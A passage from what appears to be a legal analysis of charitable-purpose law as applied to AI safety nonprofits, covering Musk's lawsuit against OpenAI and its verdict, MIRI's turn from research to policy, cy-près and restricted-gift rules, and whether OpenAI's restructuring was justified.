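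| Donor | Accepted, March 2025 and January 2026 | The judge followed the third Restatement |
| Special interest | Accepted, January 2026 | He had created the alleged trust and kept a right to advise on it |

The first failure ended a separate claim that Altman and others had made deals in which they had a personal financial interest. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who sued alongside Musk, failed for the same reason. Because Musk was refused relator status, he could sue only on his own behalf, not the public's. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) brought that refusal to the judge's attention.

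The judge accepted him as a donor in one footnote in March 2025, citing the "modern trend". She gave her full reasons ten months later in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026). She wrote that California's courts had based their law on the second Restatement and now looked to the third for guidance, so they would accept its rule on donors.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money because he had paid it through an intermediary charity and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that gives the donor immediate tax relief. The donor gives up ownership of the money and can only recommend where it goes. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument because nobody could identify a time when the funds had not followed Musk's advice, and because the opposite rule would leave donors unable to enforce a large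 share of charitable gifts.

This is a generous ruling for donors. The foundation in the Los Angeles case had written terms, including a clause that moved the money to another medical school if the university failed to meet them, while Musk had only a few emails. The judge found only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial, not that he had attached conditions to his gifts. She also left it to the trial to decide whether he had sued too late.

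#### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The nine jurors considered two claims against OpenAI and its founders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

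On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury unanimously rejected both claims because of timing. It found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026), so the charitable-trust claim was out of time. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it as the court's own that day (Associated Press, 2026). She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

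That evidence may have been what the January order describes. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the draft terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk countered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. He said he had not known how much it had moved out of the nonprofit, or how little the cap on profits meant, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

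The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form (the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, what its terms were or whether OpenAI had broken them. They also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved too badly himself to deserve a remedy (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's restructuring was consistent with its charitable purpose, and no judge or jury has ruled on that question.

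The finding was about what Musk knew, so it does not settle whether anyone else would be too late to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, while Musk had three. Time limits protect charities and their partners from old claims, including partners like Microsoft, which had committed billions by the time Musk sued. But they suit a sudden breach better than a gradual one, because a donor may not be able to prove a gradual breach until it is too late to sue.

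Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. As of May 2026, he had only announced the appeal (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026). Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when someone learned something is a question of fact. An appeal could also put Musk's one clear success at risk, because OpenAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to hold that he had no right to sue.

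### Negotiated settlements and court rulings

While Musk was preparing for trial, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the restructuring agreements, which set conditions on OpenAI's plans. They reached the agreements in October 2025, less than a year after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to restructure, and did not ask a court to decide whether the plans were lawful. Musk's case took 21 months and ended on a preliminary question.

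The attorneys general also had more leverage than any donor. OpenAI told Bonta that its recent investors had made their money conditional on a change of structure in the near term. The two offices could put that money at risk by withholding approval and delaying the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It is hard to say how much the offices influenced that decision, because Musk's lawsuit and the coalition's campaign were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

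Negotiating a settlement gave the officials speed and leverage, but a settlement need not disclose any evidence, and officials do not have to explain why they accepted one term and gave up another. The lawsuit, by contrast, made public Brockman's notes and a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". A settlement also creates no precedent. Lawyers still argue from *Jackson v. Phillips* because the judges gave reasons. The next AI nonprofit that wants to restructure can learn from the OpenAI agreements what two officials accepted, but not what the law requires.

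People outside the negotiations may also have no way to object. In 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court refused to let former pupils of the Milton Hershey School challenge an agreement between the school's trustees and the state's attorney general. If an attorney general settles for too little, the remedy is usually political.

Private lawsuits are still not a good substitute. Musk owned a competitor, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge thought this bid weakened his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm. A private plaintiff can also drop a case for private reasons. The judge had encouraged both sides to settle, and Musk reportedly proposed a settlement to Brockman two days before the trial (The Ringer, 2026). A settlement could have ended the case on terms that suited both sides but did nothing for the charity's purpose.

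An attorney general and a charity can combine the two methods by negotiating terms and then asking a judge to approve them, with written reasons, after a public hearing. A judge who hears only from parties who already agree may not learn what is wrong with the deal, but admitting one well-informed objector, such as a major donor or a group like the coalition, would reduce that problem. The combined process would also be slower. If the charity's investors have set a deadline, even a few months of hearings could be too long, and the attorney general would have to decide whether a published ruling was worth the risk of losing the deal.

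## When an AI safety nonprofit can no longer pursue its mission

In 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, stopped treating technical research as its main work because its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It probably did not need a court's permission to make this change, mainly because it had worded its purpose broadly. The change would have been much harder for a charity with a narrower stated purpose, or with most of its money restricted to one kind of research.

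### MIRI's turn from research to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems pursue goals that are good for people. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon, lists several later changes of approach, the last of which was an engineering-heavy research programme that began in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

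Bourgon gives two reasons for the change in 2023. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement calling the risk a global priority. MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change its "new top priority", and the following month MIRI (2024) confirmed that it now put these and governance research ahead of technical alignment research. One staff member disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still MIRI's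 greater advantage in the medium to long term.

According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, spending on research fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000. The research had also changed, and MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes it as work "in service of AI governance goals".

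MIRI's legal purpose does not seem to have changed. Its 2024 tax return states the purpose as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", and lists four ways to do this: research, raising awareness, advising people around the world and, if necessary, building such a system with humane goals. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records the same wording in MIRI's return for 2013. The form also has a question about significant changes to governing documents, and MIRI described none for 2024. A tax return is weaker evidence than the articles of incorporation, but it suggests that the board thought the old purpose already covered the new work.

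That view seems right, since raising awareness and giving advice are both on the list. A challenger to the change of direction could point to other documents. In 2024 MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page still called it imperative to "work toward a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs". By 2026 MIRI had removed that sentence and kept the general goal. The 2025 accounts still describe MIRI's method as "research and study of the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". The court in *Queen of Angels* relied on statements of this kind, but the articles in that case never mentioned clinics. MIRI is a Georgia corporation based in Berkeley, so a challenger might try to persuade the attorney general of Georgia or California to act.

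MIRI attracted large donations after it changed its mission. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, raised $1.8 million from about 350 people, plus $1.6 million in matching money. The 155 donors who had given before supplied 62% of the $1.8 million. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Like the March of Dimes, MIRI could describe its new mission and let people decide whether to fund it. The figures do not show what earlier donors who stopped giving thought of the change.

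### Broad and narrow purposes

MIRI might have had to go to court to change course if it had kept its original purpose. Timelines records that the purpose stated on its tax returns from 2000 to 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A campaign to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI would be hard to reconcile with that purpose. MIRI added support for research and a research community in 2007, and a general aim of improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology in 2010. By the time it wanted to change course, its purpose described an outcome and left the method largely open.

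Safe AI London Ltd, an English charity set up in June 2023, exists to advance education in AI safety, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Guardians of Humanity's Charter, a California advocacy group, campaigns for all of humanity to share in the control, ownership and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Articles of Incorporation* (2024) state this purpose and allow only an insubstantial amount of other activity. The group is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, so it has more freedom to lobby than a 501(c)(3) charity.

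Nonprofit Law Blog's *Purpose Statement* offers broad sample articles of incorporation that allow any purpose the tax code treats as charitable. It suggests putting the mission in the bylaws, or adding a specific purpose to the articles if the founders want to stop future boards from drifting away from that purpose.

The table applies each wording to the same decision, a turn from research or education to campaigning for a halt to AI development.

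| Purpose | Could the organisation make the turn without changing its purpose? |
|---|---|
| MIRI, 2000–2006: create a friendly, self-improving AI | Probably not, because a halt would prevent the thing it exists to create |
| MIRI since 2013: ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact | Yes |
| Safe AI London: advance education in AI safety | Only in part. It may contribute to public debate, but an English charity cannot have a change in the law as its main purpose |
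| Guardians of Humanity's Charter: campaign for everyone to share in AGI | Probably not, because its purpose is to share AGI and not to prevent it |
| Nonprofit Law Blog's sample: any charitable purpose | Yes, and it could also leave AI altogether |

An AI safety nonprofit that could not move to other work within its existing purpose would have to amend that purpose, and the limits on using funds it already holds for new purposes would then apply. An English charitable company also needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes.

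A nonprofit's narrow purpose does not always keep its assets in the same field after it dissolves. If Guardians of Humanity's Charter dissolves, its articles allow its assets to go to any tax-exempt nonprofit that works exclusively for "philanthropic social welfare purposes", whether or not that nonprofit works on AI. A board that found the organisation's purpose too restrictive could therefore dissolve it and choose a recipient with a very different mission.

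A broad purpose lets an organisation change direction without going to court, but it also lets whoever runs the organisation decide its mission. An article in Verdict, a legal commentary site, describes broad charters like the Ford Foundation's, which covers "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes", as a built-in form of cy-près with managers in place of a judge. It adds that Henry Ford probably would not have liked the results. Founders who expect the science to change quickly have good reason to accept that risk. MIRI's present wording seems a sensible compromise, because it lets the board choose almost any method but would not let the board switch to poverty relief.

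### How each kind of failure would fare in court

A charity that thinks its research is too slow to matter would have trouble showing that its purpose has failed. It can still do the research, if that is its purpose, and if its purpose is instead to make advanced AI safe, that purpose has not failed while other means remain. The Restatement's commentary does allow cy-près where trustees could carry out a purpose but doing so would not achieve the donor's charitable aim. The trustees would have to prove that the research was close to futile. After the Buck case, showing that policy work would do more good is unlikely to be enough.

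If the problem of AI safety were solved, a court could follow the precedents of the leper hospital and Lady Mico's fund for slaves. It would be harder to prove that the problem had been solved. A trial could show that Salk's vaccine prevented polio, but a method that controls today's AI models may fail on stronger ones. Companies that sell the models would also have an interest in calling them safe. A judge would probably want broad agreement among independent researchers that no useful work remained. Before then, a charity with far more money than the remaining work required could argue that keeping it all for that work would be wasteful.

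The danger could also arrive first. Suppose a charity exists to prevent anyone from building AI that outperforms humans at most work, and a company then builds it. The purpose has become impossible, and limiting the harm from such systems would be a close substitute. The parties would probably argue about whether the event had really happened, since experts define human-level AI in different ways. MIRI's wording reduces this problem because the effects of creating such a system would continue for years, and the charity could keep trying to improve them. (In the worst case there would be no court to ask.)

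A new law against training large models, which is close to what MIRI wants, would stop a charity from training them to study how they deceive people. Such a ban could allow cy-près under section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code but not, by itself, under Delaware's section 3541. Under either rule, a judge would first ask whether the charity could get an exemption or do similar work on smaller models.

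Other research depends on access that only the leading AI companies can give, such as access to the internal workings of an unreleased model. If they all refused, the charity's position would resemble that of the Hawaiian Humane Society, whose plans for its land all proved unworkable. The charity would need to document its requests and the refusals, explain why openly published models would not be enough, and show that the refusals were likely to last. A company could weaken the case by offering limited access shortly before the hearing.

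A charity that runs out of money for rent and salaries often still has restricted funds that it cannot spend on them. The Orlando Museum of Art was in this position after the FBI seized supposed Jean-Michel Basquiat paintings, which turned out to be forgeries, from one of its exhibitions. The museum was running a $1 million deficit on a $4 million budget when it received $1.8 million from a trust for buying new art. It asked a court to let it spend the money on supporting its existing collection, arguing that it had to survive now to add to the collection later. Florida's attorney general supported the request, but some donors worried that the museum would divert other gifts for art. An AI safety charity could make the same argument about a fellowship fund if it could no longer pay the staff who ran the fellowships. The Corcoran ruling would help it, but the judge would ask whether a financially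 stronger charity could take over the programme.

A charity can also lose the people its work depends on. If only three researchers understand a method and all of them join a company, the charity may have money that nobody can spend as the donor intended. A judge would expect the charity to have tried to train or hire others.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI and other threats to humanity's future, closed in April 2024. It was part of the university's philosophy faculty and not a separate charity, so its closure did not dissolve a charity or trigger a dissolution clause. The terms of any unspent gift would determine whether the university could keep the money and what it could use it for.

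### Forecasts as evidence

Several of these claims would require a judge to accept a prediction. The Corcoran trustees succeeded with predictions about their finances, while Girard College's board did not. A forecast about advanced AI would be harder to defend than either, because there are no similar past events to check it against. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years. One researcher expected it to take 52 years. If people within one organisation differ this much, opponents should easily find an expert who thinks there is still time for the research to work.

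US federal judges, and judges in many states, also screen expert evidence by asking whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it. A personal estimate of when AI will surpass humans would do badly on all three criteria.

A charity can often prove narrower facts instead of relying on such an estimate. It could show that its method had produced nothing useful for current models after seven years, that its researchers had given up, and that other groups had abandoned the method too. A statement like the one Soares made in 2020 would help, since people seldom announce that their own programme has failed. But it would show only that the speaker had lost hope, and a judge would still want to see the results behind it. The other side could respond with a dissent like the one in Bourgon's footnote.

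Forecasts also change, and until shortly before 2023 MIRI had much more hope in technical solutions than in an international agreement. A judge might worry that a charity that changed its mind so recently would return in two years with the opposite request. On the other hand, the Buck case took about two years from petition to ruling, more than a fifth of the nine years that MIRI's researchers gave as their median. An uncertain judge could release part of the money, keep the case open and ask the charity to report back after a year. This seems better than granting or refusing the whole request when nobody can yet answer the question it depends on.

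### Restricted gifts

Even a charity with a broad purpose must obey the restrictions on individual gifts. Most of these restrictions are governed by the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which every state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form. Under the act, a restriction can come from the charity's own written appeals for money as well as from a contract, so an email asking people to "fund our interpretability team" can limit how the charity spends their donations.

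Section 6 of the act gives a charity four ways to change a restriction:

1. **Donor consent.** The donor can release or change the restriction in writing, as long as the money still goes to one of the charity's charitable purposes.
2. **A court order on management.** A judge can change restrictions on how the charity manages or invests the fund, much as in deviation.
3. **A court order on purpose.** A judge can apply cy-près on the same four grounds as under the Uniform Trust Code, as long as the new use is consistent with the charitable purposes in the gift document.
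4. **Notice to the attorney general.** For a small, old fund, the charity can make the change itself, subject to the same grounds for failure and the same limit on the new use.

Most AI safety charities will rely on the donor's permission to redirect a gift. In older cy-près cases the donors had usually died, but many large donors to AI safety are living people or foundations that still exist. A charity cannot ask permission from donors who gave cryptocurrency anonymously.

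The fourth route will rarely help, because the standard version requires a fund to be more than twenty years old. MIRI only began accepting donations in April 2001, and most organisations in the field are much younger. The limit on a fund's size varies by state. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* reports that Illinois raised it from $25,000 to $50,000 and Ohio raised it to $250,000.

Donors may have trouble enforcing these restrictions. The act does not address whether they can sue. In *Hardt v. Vitae Foundation*, a Missouri appeal court refused to apply the Uniform Trust Code's rule on donors to a nonprofit corporation. A Utah court rejected a similar claim against Brigham Young University. California's courts are more willing to hear donors' claims, so the same gift may be easier to protect there.

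Whether a charity can use a gift for different work after its plans change depends on what the donor restricted. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI its largest gift before 2026, in tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend up to $2.5 million of this in each of the next four years and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. This last and largest part became available after MIRI had moved away from technical research. The announcement mentions no limit on the kind of work, so MIRI was free to spend the money on outreach.

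MIRI has held very little money for specific purposes. Its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists $9 million in restricted funds at the end of 2023, but all except about $420,000 was restricted only by date. Nearly all of that $420,000 was for AI Impacts, a separate research project. If donors had restricted most of the $9 million to alignment research, MIRI would have needed their consent or a court order before spending it on its new priorities.

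### A charity with one abandoned method

Suppose a California nonprofit called Harbour, which works to reduce the risks of advanced AI, has $20 million. Donors gave $6 million of this for formal verification, a method used to try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. Harbour's researchers have concluded that the method does not work on modern AI models, and the board wants to test models for dangerous abilities instead.

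The directors can spend the other $14 million on testing after an ordinary vote, because the purpose covers both kinds of work. The $6 million came from four sources.

| Source | Amount | What Harbour needs |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation that still exists | $3,500,000 | The foundation's written consent |
| A donor who died in 2024 | $1,500,000 | A court order |
| About 400 people who answered an online appeal for the verification team | $980,000 | Consent from those it can reach, and a court order for the rest |
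| A gift made in 2003 | $20,000 | Notice to the attorney general, then a sixty-day wait |

Harbour can free more than half of the restricted money without going to court if the foundation agrees. Otherwise, it can still petition the court, but a living donor who objects will be a strong witness against it.

The dead donor's $1.5 million is the hardest part. Harbour's decision to abandon verification does not prove that verification has failed. If two university groups are still making progress on it, a judge may well tell Harbour to pay them to do the work. If everyone else has also given up, Harbour has a good case that the purpose is impracticable.

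The new use would then depend on the will. If the donor left the money "for formal verification, so that AI systems will be safe", testing for dangerous abilities would serve the stated aim. If the will mentions only formal verification, another mathematical approach to safety would be a closer fit. If the donor had put the money in a Delaware trust instead, section 3541 would probably prevent any change.

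The online appeal could cause trouble out of proportion to the sum involved. Harbour would have to trace hundreds of people, many of whom made $50 donations years ago. It could have avoided this with one sentence in the appeal saying that it might use the money for other AI safety work if the team closed.

### Clauses to write in advance

Founders and donors can write clauses that set out what should happen if a mission fails. These clauses can prevent years of litigation, but they also give someone the power to move the money, and that person may misuse that power.

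The simplest clause names a successor to receive the money if the charity dissolves or abandons a programme. This gives the court or the board a clear answer, but the successor may have closed, changed its views or started working for an AI company by the time the clause takes effect. The successor also stands to gain if the first charity fails. Directors who run both organisations, as the trustees in the Knapp case did, could declare a failure to suit themselves. A better clause would list several successors in order, skip any that no longer do the work and exclude any that share directors with the charity.

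A **defined trigger** specifies the event that counts as failure. OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with and start assisting a rival project that gets close to AGI is a well-known example, though it governs conduct and not the transfer of charitable property. The best triggers are events that an outsider can check, such as every leading developer refusing the charity access to its models for two years. "When alignment is solved" is a poor trigger because people will disagree about whether it has happened.

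Even a clear trigger can be manipulated. A board that wanted to leave the field could ask only weakly for access, and a company that wanted the charity to stay in the field could grant just enough access to avoid setting off the trigger. People can also stretch the meaning of the words. Benjamin Ferguson, who died in 1905, left $1 million to the Art Institute of Chicago for public statues and monuments. In the 1930s the institute persuaded a court that a monument could be a building, and it later used the fund to help pay for an administrative wing. According to the Verdict article, the institute could easily have done what Ferguson wanted. An AI charity could similarly stretch "safety" to cover almost any work that makes a model more reliable and so more profitable.

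An **outside assessor**, such as a panel of three researchers, can decide whether the purpose has failed. They would understand the science better than most judges and could decide in weeks. The main difficulty is independence, because many of the people best qualified to judge AI research work for AI companies or hope to, or depend on the same few donors. A board that appoints and pays the panel can also choose members whose views it already knows. The founder should therefore have someone other than the board appoint the panel, and require written reasons, to be sent to the attorney general. The clause cannot make the panel's decision immune from challenge, just as Francis Jackson's will could not free his trustees from outside supervision.

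A **spend-down date** requires the charity to spend all its money by a fixed year. This suits donors who expect the critical period for AI to come soon, and it leaves less money for a later board to redirect. But as the deadline approaches, directors may make large grants to friends' organisations or fund weak projects just to empty the account. The donor's forecast may also be wrong, and a fund that closes in 2032 can't help if the most important work begins in 2035. A donor could reduce this risk by letting the assessors extend the date once, for a fixed number of years.

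The broadest of these powers is the **variance power** of community foundations, which pool gifts from many donors for the benefit of a city or region. Frederick Goff, a banker, made it a central feature of the Cleveland Foundation in 1914 because he disliked the control that dead donors had over charitable money. Federal tax rules now expect a community foundation's board to be able to change a restriction that becomes "unnecessary, incapable of fulfillment, or inconsistent with the charitable needs of the community". The board can do this without a court. The last ground is much wider than impracticability, and would let a board act on the kind of argument that failed in the Buck case. (The San Francisco Foundation is itself a community foundation, but it still went to court over Beryl Buck's trust.)

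The reference to the community creates a particular risk for AI safety, because research on advanced AI benefits people everywhere rather than in one region. A donor might give a community foundation $5 million for this research, and ten years later the board could decide in good faith that the region needs housing more. The donor's family would have little basis for a challenge, because by making the gift the donor accepted the board's power to redirect it.

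An ordinary AI safety charity could write a similar power into its gift agreements. Donors would then rely almost entirely on the board's judgment, so the agreement should at least limit any new use of the gift to reducing the risks of advanced AI.

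## Whether OpenAI's purpose had become impracticable

OpenAI has never asked a court to find that its charitable purpose has failed, but a plan it announced in December 2024 came close to assuming that it had. The nonprofit would give up control of the business and make grants for other causes, on the grounds that investors would not put in enough money under the existing structure. Two scholars of nonprofit law replied that OpenAI first had to pass the test for cy-près and probably could not. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, and no judge considered the scholars' argument.

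### The purpose and the structure built around it

Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law, quotes the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The certificate lists conducting or funding AI research as one way to do this. It also lets the nonprofit support the safe development and distribution of the technology "and its associated benefits", for example through educational projects or research on safety policy.

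An older version of the certificate described a kind of work instead of an outcome. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes it as providing for "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". If a court followed the *Hahnemann* ruling, gifts that OpenAI received under the older wording might still be restricted to the older purpose. The two purposes overlap heavily, but only the older one commits OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology, which Musk claimed was a condition of his gifts.

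In 2019 the board decided that donations would not pay for the work and set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. The agreements investors signed put the charitable purpose ahead of profit and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI promised that most of the board's members would hold no stake in it. Chan Loui cites an estimate that the arrangement attracted more than $20 billion.

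The board used its control most visibly in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the directors acted responsibly if, as it seemed, they feared they could no longer supervise Altman. They add that the staff stood to gain from the company's valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. OpenAI has rejected the suggestion that the staff acted for money. Whatever the staff's motives, the nonprofit found it very hard to use a power it clearly held.

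By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted far more capital, and it said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under its plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and spend its share of the profits on "health care, education, and science". In April 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. According to Chan Loui, it risked having to return $20 billion of that if it had not restructured by the end of the year.

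### Chan Loui and Horwitz's analysis

Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, applied the four usual grounds for failure to this plan in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). They argued that two of the grounds did not apply, because no law forbids anyone to make AGI benefit humanity and nothing had happened to make it impossible. Chan Loui later added that many people thought the purpose was more important than ever because AGI seemed to be getting close.

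Waste did not fit either, because OpenAI said it had too little money, not too much. The remaining ground was impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz call ill-defined and rarely applied. They doubt that a court would accept investors' dislike of the nonprofit's constraints as proof of it. In their view, OpenAI's purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI, so a shortage of capital for the race did not make that purpose impracticable. Chan Loui reports that AI experts who fear an uncontrolled race argue similarly that the nonprofit could pursue AGI more slowly and carefully, and that its structure existed to let it do so.

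Even if OpenAI had proved that its original purpose had failed, they thought the new causes were probably not close enough to it. Grants for health care, education and science can do a lot of good but have little to do with making sure that AGI benefits everyone. If the nonprofit did give up control, they wanted it to monitor and report on AI companies, including OpenAI. They also wanted it to receive a fair price for everything it held, including the control it gave up, and to have a board on which most members had no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners.

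The choice of substitute purpose would depend somewhat on the standard a court used. Monitoring AI companies is much closer to the original purpose than paying for schools, so a court would choose it under "as nearly as possible" and probably under "reasonably approximates". The Uniform Trust Code requires only consistency with the original charitable purposes. A grant for an AI system that helps diagnose disease might meet that standard, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation covers spreading the technology's benefits, but a grant for an ordinary hospital ward would not.

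Their four grounds are those of American law generally. Delaware's law could have helped or hurt OpenAI, depending on whether the Court of Chancery applied trust law or corporate law. If the court had treated the nonprofit's assets as trust property under section 3541, impracticability would not have been a ground for redirecting them, and OpenAI would have had no argument. If it had applied only corporate law, the directors could have voted to amend the purpose, and the dispute would have been about whether they had met their "special duty" under *Oberly*. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz read Delaware's cases as tying a charity's general assets to that charity's own purposes. On that reading, a vote alone could not have redirected the assets the nonprofit already had.

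### The case for the plan

OpenAI did not defend its plan in terms of cy-près. Its fullest account of the money problem is a letter it sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2025, after it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. But the letter contains most of what a lawyer would have needed to argue that OpenAI's purpose had become impracticable.

The founders had expected to fund OpenAI through donations, but computing power proved too expensive for that. OpenAI told Bonta that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2025, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year on AI and Google $75 billion. All of Musk's gifts would have covered about four and a half hours of Google's budget. OpenAI also had to hire researchers to whom these companies were offering large sums, and it could not give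 them ordinary shares. Many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure.

OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, supplies the second step needed to connect money with the purpose. Under the Charter, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI changes society, and advocacy on policy and safety will not be enough. This is a serious argument. A lab that has fallen two years behind does not have the most capable models to test its safety methods on. Other companies have less reason to copy its practices, and the best researchers leave. If shareholders then own the leading labs entirely, AGI may arrive with nobody in charge whose legal duty is to the public. OpenAI warned Bonta of almost the same outcome, in which a few people and companies with no charitable mission control the technology.

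The law offers some support, since the Restatement's commentary does not require strict impossibility. Tait's argument against making charities wait until they are nearly insolvent applies especially well to a frontier lab. By the time OpenAI could prove that it was no longer able to compete, it would be too late to use the money that might have kept it competitive.

OpenAI had another possible answer that would have avoided cy-près. According to Chan Loui, the company's position appeared to be that the nonprofit would keep its purpose and change only its activities, from controlling a lab to giving away a share of the profits. The certificate partly supports this, since it allows the nonprofit to fund research as well as conduct it and does not mention control of a company. OpenAI also had no subsidiary to control until 2019. Chan Loui accepts that the argument would be plausible for a charity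 with a general purpose, but thinks OpenAI's purpose was too closely tied to overseeing the development of AGI.

### Building AGI or ensuring that it benefits humanity

Much of this disagreement comes from describing the mission in two ways, as building AGI or as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. A charity that cannot afford the computers cannot achieve the first, but it can still pursue the second in other ways, such as testing other companies' models, paying for safety research or advising governments.

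The certificate uses the second description. OpenAI has used both. Its letter to Bonta refers to the mission of "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and, elsewhere, to its mission "to build AGI" that does so. OpenAI has also said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the same result. Chan Loui and Horwitz have the better argument about failure, because a court would start from the certificate, and running short of capital for one method does not make the outcome impracticable.

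The argument from influence is harder to dismiss, because its premise is that a leading lab is the only method likely to work, and a court could hear evidence on that. But even if the argument is right, it does not justify the December 2024 plan. If the nonprofit can influence AGI only through a leading lab, it has a strong reason to keep control of the one it has. Under the plan, the company's directors would have had to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns, and only shareholders could have sued them for getting the balance wrong. To defend the plan, OpenAI would have had to show both that humanity needed it at the frontier and that it would stay faithful to its purpose without the nonprofit in control, which depends on trusting whoever runs the company.

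OpenAI's claim that it was changing only its activities is a little stronger than Chan Loui allows, because the certificate doesn't mention control and Illinois's highest court let a Methodist corporation leave one hospital on the grounds that its purpose covered "hospitals" in general. In California, however, judges also look at what a charity has done and promised. For years OpenAI had told investors, staff and the public that the nonprofit's control protected the mission. Former employees wrote in a court brief that control was a "fundamental safeguard", and OpenAI quoted the phrase approvingly in its own letter. A court that followed *Queen of Angels* could treat control as part of the purpose. OpenAI's claim also covers only grants related to AI, since a nonprofit that gave up its lab to fund schools, rather than AI safety research, would have changed its purpose.

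Later events weakened the claim that the nonprofit's control deterred investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors, and investors still went ahead with their funding. The restructuring did give them ordinary shares with uncapped returns and reduce the nonprofit's day-to-day power over the business, so the old structure may well have been unworkable. But OpenAI could fix that without ending the nonprofit's control. A judge might also have asked how far OpenAI had caused its own difficulty, since it had accepted $40 billion on terms that made restructuring urgent.

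### A plan for losing the race

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It explained that it feared a late race without time for adequate safety precautions. As a typical trigger, it suggested a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

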